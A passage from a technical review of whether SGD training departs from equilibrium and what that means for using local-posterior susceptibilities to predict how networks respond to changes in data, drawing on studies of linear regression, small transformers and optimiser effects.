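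The most informative comparison would be with data chosen using gradients alone. The sampler used nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, so in directions with curvature below about 167, the covariances mostly reflect dot products of gradients, as in the language test by Kreer and colleagues. One could compute these dot products directly at the trained network, with less than a hundredth of the computation, and use them in the same pseudo-inverse. Retraining with the resulting data weights would show whether sampling the posterior improves the choice of data.

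## Where equilibrium fails in actual training: the tests of 2026

Patterning works only if a retrained network changes roughly as the local posterior does. The posterior is an equilibrium distribution, but training may be far from equilibrium. Several studies from 2026 examined this gap in models simple enough to solve and in small transformers.

### A model that remembers where it started

Li and Goldenfeld analysed linear regression trained by SGD. A linear model with fixed "teacher" weights generates the labels, with added noise of variance D, and a second linear model is trained on these labels. At each step, each example enters the batch with probability γ (here γ is not the strength of a penalty). The key quantity is α, the number of weights divided by the number of training examples.

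Suppose we nudge one weight during training. The response function gives the average share of the nudge that remains after a time t, and adding it up over all later times gives the susceptibility. For α below 1, Li and Goldenfeld derive

χ = α / [γ(1 − α)] and test error = D / (1 − α)

At α = 0.5 (for example, 1,000 weights and 2,000 examples), χ is 1/γ, which equals 2 if each batch contains half the examples. The test error is 2D, twice the unavoidable error from label noise. At α = 0.9, χ is 9/γ and the test error is 10D. Both diverge as α approaches 1, because the curvature in the flattest directions approaches zero.

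At α = 2, with 2,000 weights and 1,000 examples, the examples can constrain only 1,000 directions in weight space. The loss is constant along the other 1,000, so the part of a nudge in those directions never decays. The response therefore levels off at (α − 1)/α = 1/2, the share of flat directions. A constant force F then moves the average weight at a speed of F/2 indefinitely. The susceptibility is undefined because the average weight never reaches a final displacement.

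The starting point persists for the same reason. Training corrects the initial error only in the directions that the examples constrain, so the test error for α above 1 is

C₀(α − 1)/α + Dα/(α − 1)

where C₀ is the mean squared difference between the initial weights and the teacher's. Let D = 1 and let the teacher's weights have a mean square of 1. At α = 2, a model that starts with all weights at zero ends with a test error of 2.5. One that starts with random weights of variance 1 ends with a test error of 3, although both fit the training data perfectly.

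This memory is a lasting displacement of the weights, which do not move without a force. Li and Goldenfeld compare it to the current in a superconductor, but that current flows indefinitely.

Their force also acts directly on the weights, and a change of data may not be able to reproduce it. The gradient of a training example lies within the constrained directions, so reweighting existing examples cannot push the model along a flat direction. If the model fits every example exactly, a mild reweighting does not change where training ends. Examples with new inputs, however, can push the model along directions that used to be flat.

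### What regularisation changes

A penalty (κ/2)|w|² on the weights removes the memory by adding a curvature of κ in every direction. With κ = 0.01, a nudge along a flat direction shrinks by a factor of e in 100 units of time, or 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. For α = 2, D = 1 and γ = 1, Li and Goldenfeld's formula gives a test error of about 2.43 from any starting point.

The susceptibility is finite again, at about 51. The flat half of the directions contributes 50 of this, because each flat direction responds by 1/κ. The total therefore depends mostly on the choice of penalty, just as the local posterior's response along flat directions depends mostly on its own penalty.

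Batch sampling also affects the final result when there is a penalty. Li and Goldenfeld's equations suggest that this is because leaving examples out weakens the pull of the data but not that of the penalty, so using half the examples at each step has the same final effect as doubling κ. Li and Goldenfeld instead attribute the effect to SGD escaping sharp minima, but their loss has only one minimum.

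In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) studied a nonlinear network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. With a penalty on the weights, noiseless training reaches the global minimum if the network is wide enough and gets trapped at a higher loss if it is too narrow. So having many weights doesn't by itself make training depend on its starting point. The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions that they support with simulations but don't prove.

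### Which fluctuations obey the theorem?

Li and Goldenfeld report that the dynamic fluctuation-dissipation theorem holds exactly for α below 1 and fails for α above 1. Their temperature, C₀/2, depends on the starting point but not on the learning rate or the batches, because they let the learning rate go to zero. In that limit, and without a penalty, batch sampling only slows training and adds no lasting noise. The correlations in their theorem come from weights that are still moving from their starting values towards the solution.

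The result therefore doesn't show that one could compute correct responses from the covariances of weights recorded late in an SGD run. At a finite learning rate the weights keep fluctuating when α is below 1, but probably not with a single temperature. The noise in linear regression gives similar variances in every direction, as in the earlier two-weight model, but at α = 0.5 the curvatures, and therefore the responses to a constant force, range over a factor of about 34.

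### Does any training setting act as a temperature?

Physicists often treat the learning rate divided by the batch size as a temperature. Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, varied this ratio and the size of the initial weights in a network with two hidden layers. They found one regime where the network learns well, one where the initial weights are so large that its units saturate and learning stalls, and one where the fluctuations are too strong for it to learn. The ratio is therefore useful for choosing settings, but a covariance formula requires an equilibrium temperature, and they describe training as a non-equilibrium process.

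Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, set out what a source of noise must do to count as an equilibrium temperature:

- It must be equally strong in every direction.
- It must not depend on the current weights, and in particular must not vanish at a minimum of the loss.
- It must lead to the Boltzmann distribution of the loss.

Dong applied these criteria to small two-layer transformers. In one task, some tokens in a sequence were the sum, modulo 64, of several earlier tokens, and the network had to learn to predict them. None of the candidates met the criteria, whether batch noise, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay, or combinations of these after correcting for how much they speed up training.

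SGD's noise differed in strength by a factor of 2.5 between networks that had learned the task and networks still stuck on a plateau, and dropout's noise differed by a factor of 72. If a temperature calibrated in one state were used in the other, the predicted responses would be wrong by about the same factors, even if the noise were equally strong in every direction.

For comparison, Dong added Gaussian noise of equal strength to every weight. At the best noise level, the networks learned a harder version of the task in 23 to 41 per cent less time, but they learned an easier version no faster. Dong concludes that the added noise is a true temperature. The noise meets the first two criteria by construction, but it may not meet the third, because the transformers were trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient. If the loss has curvatures of 1 and 10 in two directions,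 and the optimiser cuts the steps along the steeper one tenfold, the pull towards the minimum is the same in both. Equal noise then gives equal variances, whereas a Boltzmann distribution would have ten times the variance in the flatter direction.

The count of six failures also overstates the evidence. Learning rate and batch size only rescale the batch noise, and weight decay could not have passed because it adds no noise. Dong's case against batch noise draws partly on earlier work, including Chaudhari and Soatto's finding that this noise is confined to a small subspace. The test did not involve applying a small force and comparing the response with the fluctuations, which Mignacco and Urbani had done to define an effective temperature. The factor of 2.5 comes from comparing two very different states of a network, so the noise could vary much less within the small region around one trained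 network.

These results are a reason to use a separate sampler such as SGLD, which can meet all three criteria when its steps are small enough.

### Perturbing the optimiser and letting training continue

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (November 2026) measured responses in real training runs of one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97 with AdamW. The study continued training three times from each of 114 checkpoints, which came from 20 runs. Each continuation had two branches trained on identical batches, one with triple the weight decay for the first 200 steps. The response was the difference in log10 test loss between the branches 500 steps after the checkpoint.

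These responses had a variance of 0.133 between checkpoints and 0.009 between repeated continuations of the same checkpoint. These variances correspond to test losses that typically differed by a factor of about 2.3 between checkpoints and about 1.25 between repetitions. Differences between checkpoints thus accounted for 0.934 of the variance, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.89 to 0.97. This share was 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000.

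The share fell because the differences between repetitions grew quickly, but the differences between checkpoints grew too. In a stationary system whose past states gradually stop affecting it, the effect of a brief pulse should fade. All these checkpoints came before test accuracy first reached 95 per cent, so the networks were still learning, and the pulse presumably sped up or delayed learning in some of them.

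The study then tested whether fifteen descriptors of a checkpoint's weights, internal representations and gradients could predict how it would respond. Within a run, the variation in these descriptors that weight size and loss did not explain helped predict the response, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 on held-out runs.

Across runs, the descriptors seemed to improve the matching of checkpoints with similar responses by 16.1 per cent. But placebos that shuffled the unexplained part of the descriptors between runs gave a median improvement of 12.9 per cent, and 30 per cent of them did at least as well as the real descriptors. The test could reliably detect only a signal about 7.7 times as strong as the one the descriptors appeared to contain, so this result doesn't rule out that they contain useful information for matching.

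The negative result shows that a measurement can predict responses within a run without being comparable between runs. This could also be true of a susceptibility, but the result is not direct evidence against susceptibilities because none of the fifteen descriptors was one.

Given the reproducibility figures, a method that predicts from the checkpoint alone can explain at most about 93 per cent of the variance in single measurements after 500 steps, and 53 per cent after 2,000, even if it predicts each checkpoint's average response perfectly. A posterior covariance could be tested this way. Weight decay roughly corresponds to adding a multiple of |w|²/2 to the loss. The static response identity therefore predicts the effect of a lasting increase in weight decay from the covariance of φ with |w|²/2, but it does not cover a temporary pulse.

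### Which failures affect which covariance

The static response identity for the local posterior still holds when training is out of equilibrium, but covariances taken from SGD's own fluctuations can be invalid, as can predictions about training that rely on the local posterior.

| Departure from equilibrium | Covariance from SGD's fluctuations | Covariance from the local posterior | Predicting training from the local posterior |
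|---|---|---|---|
| No stationary state | Invalid | Valid | Depends on training time |
| Uneven or state-dependent noise | Invalid | Valid | Wrong for spread, often right for averages |
| Circulating flow | Invalid | Valid | Wrong for spread, often right for averages |
| Separate basins | Covers one basin at most | Valid for one basin | Fails if training switches basins |
| Momentum | Needs a corrected temperature | Valid | Little effect after long training |
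| Adaptive optimisers | Invalid in general | Valid | Wrong in flat directions |
| Changing learning rate | Invalid until the weights settle again | Valid | Depends on the schedule |

If the weights are still drifting, they have not reached a stationary state, and their covariance depends on when and for how long one records them. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) lists anomalous diffusion, in which the weights don't spread at the rate of an ordinary random walk, among the known features of SGD. Yaida's test can miss such a drift. The local posterior is well defined around any checkpoint, but the drifting network may leave the region that the posterior describes.

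**Uneven or state-dependent noise** rules out a single temperature, but it matters less for predicting averages. If the loss is quadratic, the average weight still moves with the minimum, as in the two-weight model. Noise also shifts the average when the loss is skewed. For the loss w²/2 + w³/6, stationarity puts the average weight at about −v/2, where v is the variance of w. New data that double the noise, and so double v from 0.01 to 0.02, would move the average from −0.005 to −0.01 even if the minimum didn't move.

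The noise may also have rare, very large values. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* reports that researchers still dispute how common these are and where they come from. If they are common enough, the variance of the weights may not settle to a finite value.

**Circulating flow.** Near a quadratic minimum, circulation also leaves the average response unchanged, because it arises from the noise. But SGD's finite step size also makes it irreversible. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that four measures of this irreversibility agree to leading order in the step size. The irreversibility acts as a small extra force that can push the weights along curves of constant loss, such as those that rescale the weights into and out of a rectified linear unit. The local posterior does not include this force, so its predictions are least reliable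 along such curves.

**Separate basins.** *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) attributes the problem to the order in which two limits are taken. The network can get stuck in a local minimum if the noise vanishes before a long training run, but it ends up at the best minimum if the posterior settles before the noise is lowered. A local posterior avoids this disagreement by describing only the basin around w*, so it can't predict when new data would send training to a different basin.

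The thermal formula for barrier-crossing rates may not apply to SGD either. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes a calculation for the squared loss, where SGD's noise is stronger at higher loss. The escape rate then depends on the logarithm of the loss at the barrier, and changes as a power of the learning rate instead of exponentially.

Momentum at the common setting of 0.9 raises the temperature in Musso's formula tenfold. Correcting for this doesn't fix uneven noise. However, momentum doesn't move the minimum, so the average response after long training is the same with or without it.

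Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. If that size is 0.001, a small extra force moves the weight 1,000 times as far per step as it would under plain SGD with the same learning rate. Flat directions, which often have small gradients, can therefore respond much faster than you would predict from the loss alone. These optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients, so two networks with identical weights can respond differently if their averages differ. The November study restored those averages at every checkpoint for this reason.

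When the learning rate drops during training, the weights may not have time to reach equilibrium at the new rate. In a direction of curvature 0.01, they need about 1,000 steps to settle at a learning rate of 0.1, and about 100,000 at 0.001. If the rate drops from 0.1 to 0.001 for the last 10,000 steps, the spread of the weights in this direction still mostly reflects the old rate. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* compares this to a liquid freezing into a glass. The schedule also affects the response to new data, because the same examples would move the weights along a flat direction about 100 times as far in one early step as in one late step.

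### The posterior as a probe of geometry

People who use susceptibilities can reply that the local posterior is meant as a tool for measuring the network, not as a description of SGD. Wang and colleagues argue that how a network computes its answers "is reflected in the local geometry of the loss landscape", and that averages over the posterior are sensitive to this geometry. On this view, using the posterior is like using X-rays to study a crystal that formed without them.

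The definitions fit this reply. The researcher picks the centre of the local posterior, and in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* even its data distribution can differ from the training distribution, so the posterior is clearly imposed on the network. The reply therefore fully answers the objection that SGD is out of equilibrium, as long as the claim is about geometry. Grouping tokens, comparing attention heads and detecting unusual inputs are all geometric uses in this sense. They still depend on accurate sampling and on the choice of β and γ, where γ is the strength of the local posterior's penalty.

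For short periods of further training, the posterior can do more than probe geometry. Suppose that new data add a small constant force h along a direction in which the loss is flat. After K steps of plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the weight has moved by ηKh. The average over the local posterior moves by nβh/γ. The two are equal if

ηK = nβ/γ

Starting from a minimum, gradient descent moves the weight by h(1 − exp(−ληK))/λ in a direction of curvature λ, and the posterior average moves by h/(λ + γ/nβ). If the settings satisfy the equation above, the two responses differ by at most about 30 per cent at any curvature. For a roughly quadratic loss, the posterior's response therefore approximates the effect of a specific amount of further training, without any assumption about SGD's stationary distribution.

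That amount can be small. It is 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 with the settings Baker and colleagues used for attention heads (nβ = 30 and γ = 300). The forecast also assumes plain gradient descent, so it doesn't apply to Adam.

It also works only for observables that change in proportion to the weights, which the excess loss does not. In the earlier network with ten weights, adding more of the example token narrows the posterior, which changes the average excess loss. But the token's loss has the same minimum as the average loss, so gradient descent starting at that minimum would not move the weights. For the excess loss, the susceptibility therefore measures curvature and can't be used to predict how the weights would change.

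The reply no longer helps when the model is retrained from scratch. In the linear model at α = 2, two runs on the same data from different random starting weights of variance 1 end with weights whose mean squared difference is 1. A local posterior around either result does not capture this difference, because it is centred on the weights that run reached. Only retraining tests can show whether a local posterior can predict the average effect of a change in data over many such runs, because the answer depends on training.

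Wang and colleagues accept this for patterning, where they treat the success of retraining as the claim to test. Wang and Murfet went further by counting their results as evidence that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours. That is a claim about SGD itself, so they cannot defend it by saying the posterior is only a probe.
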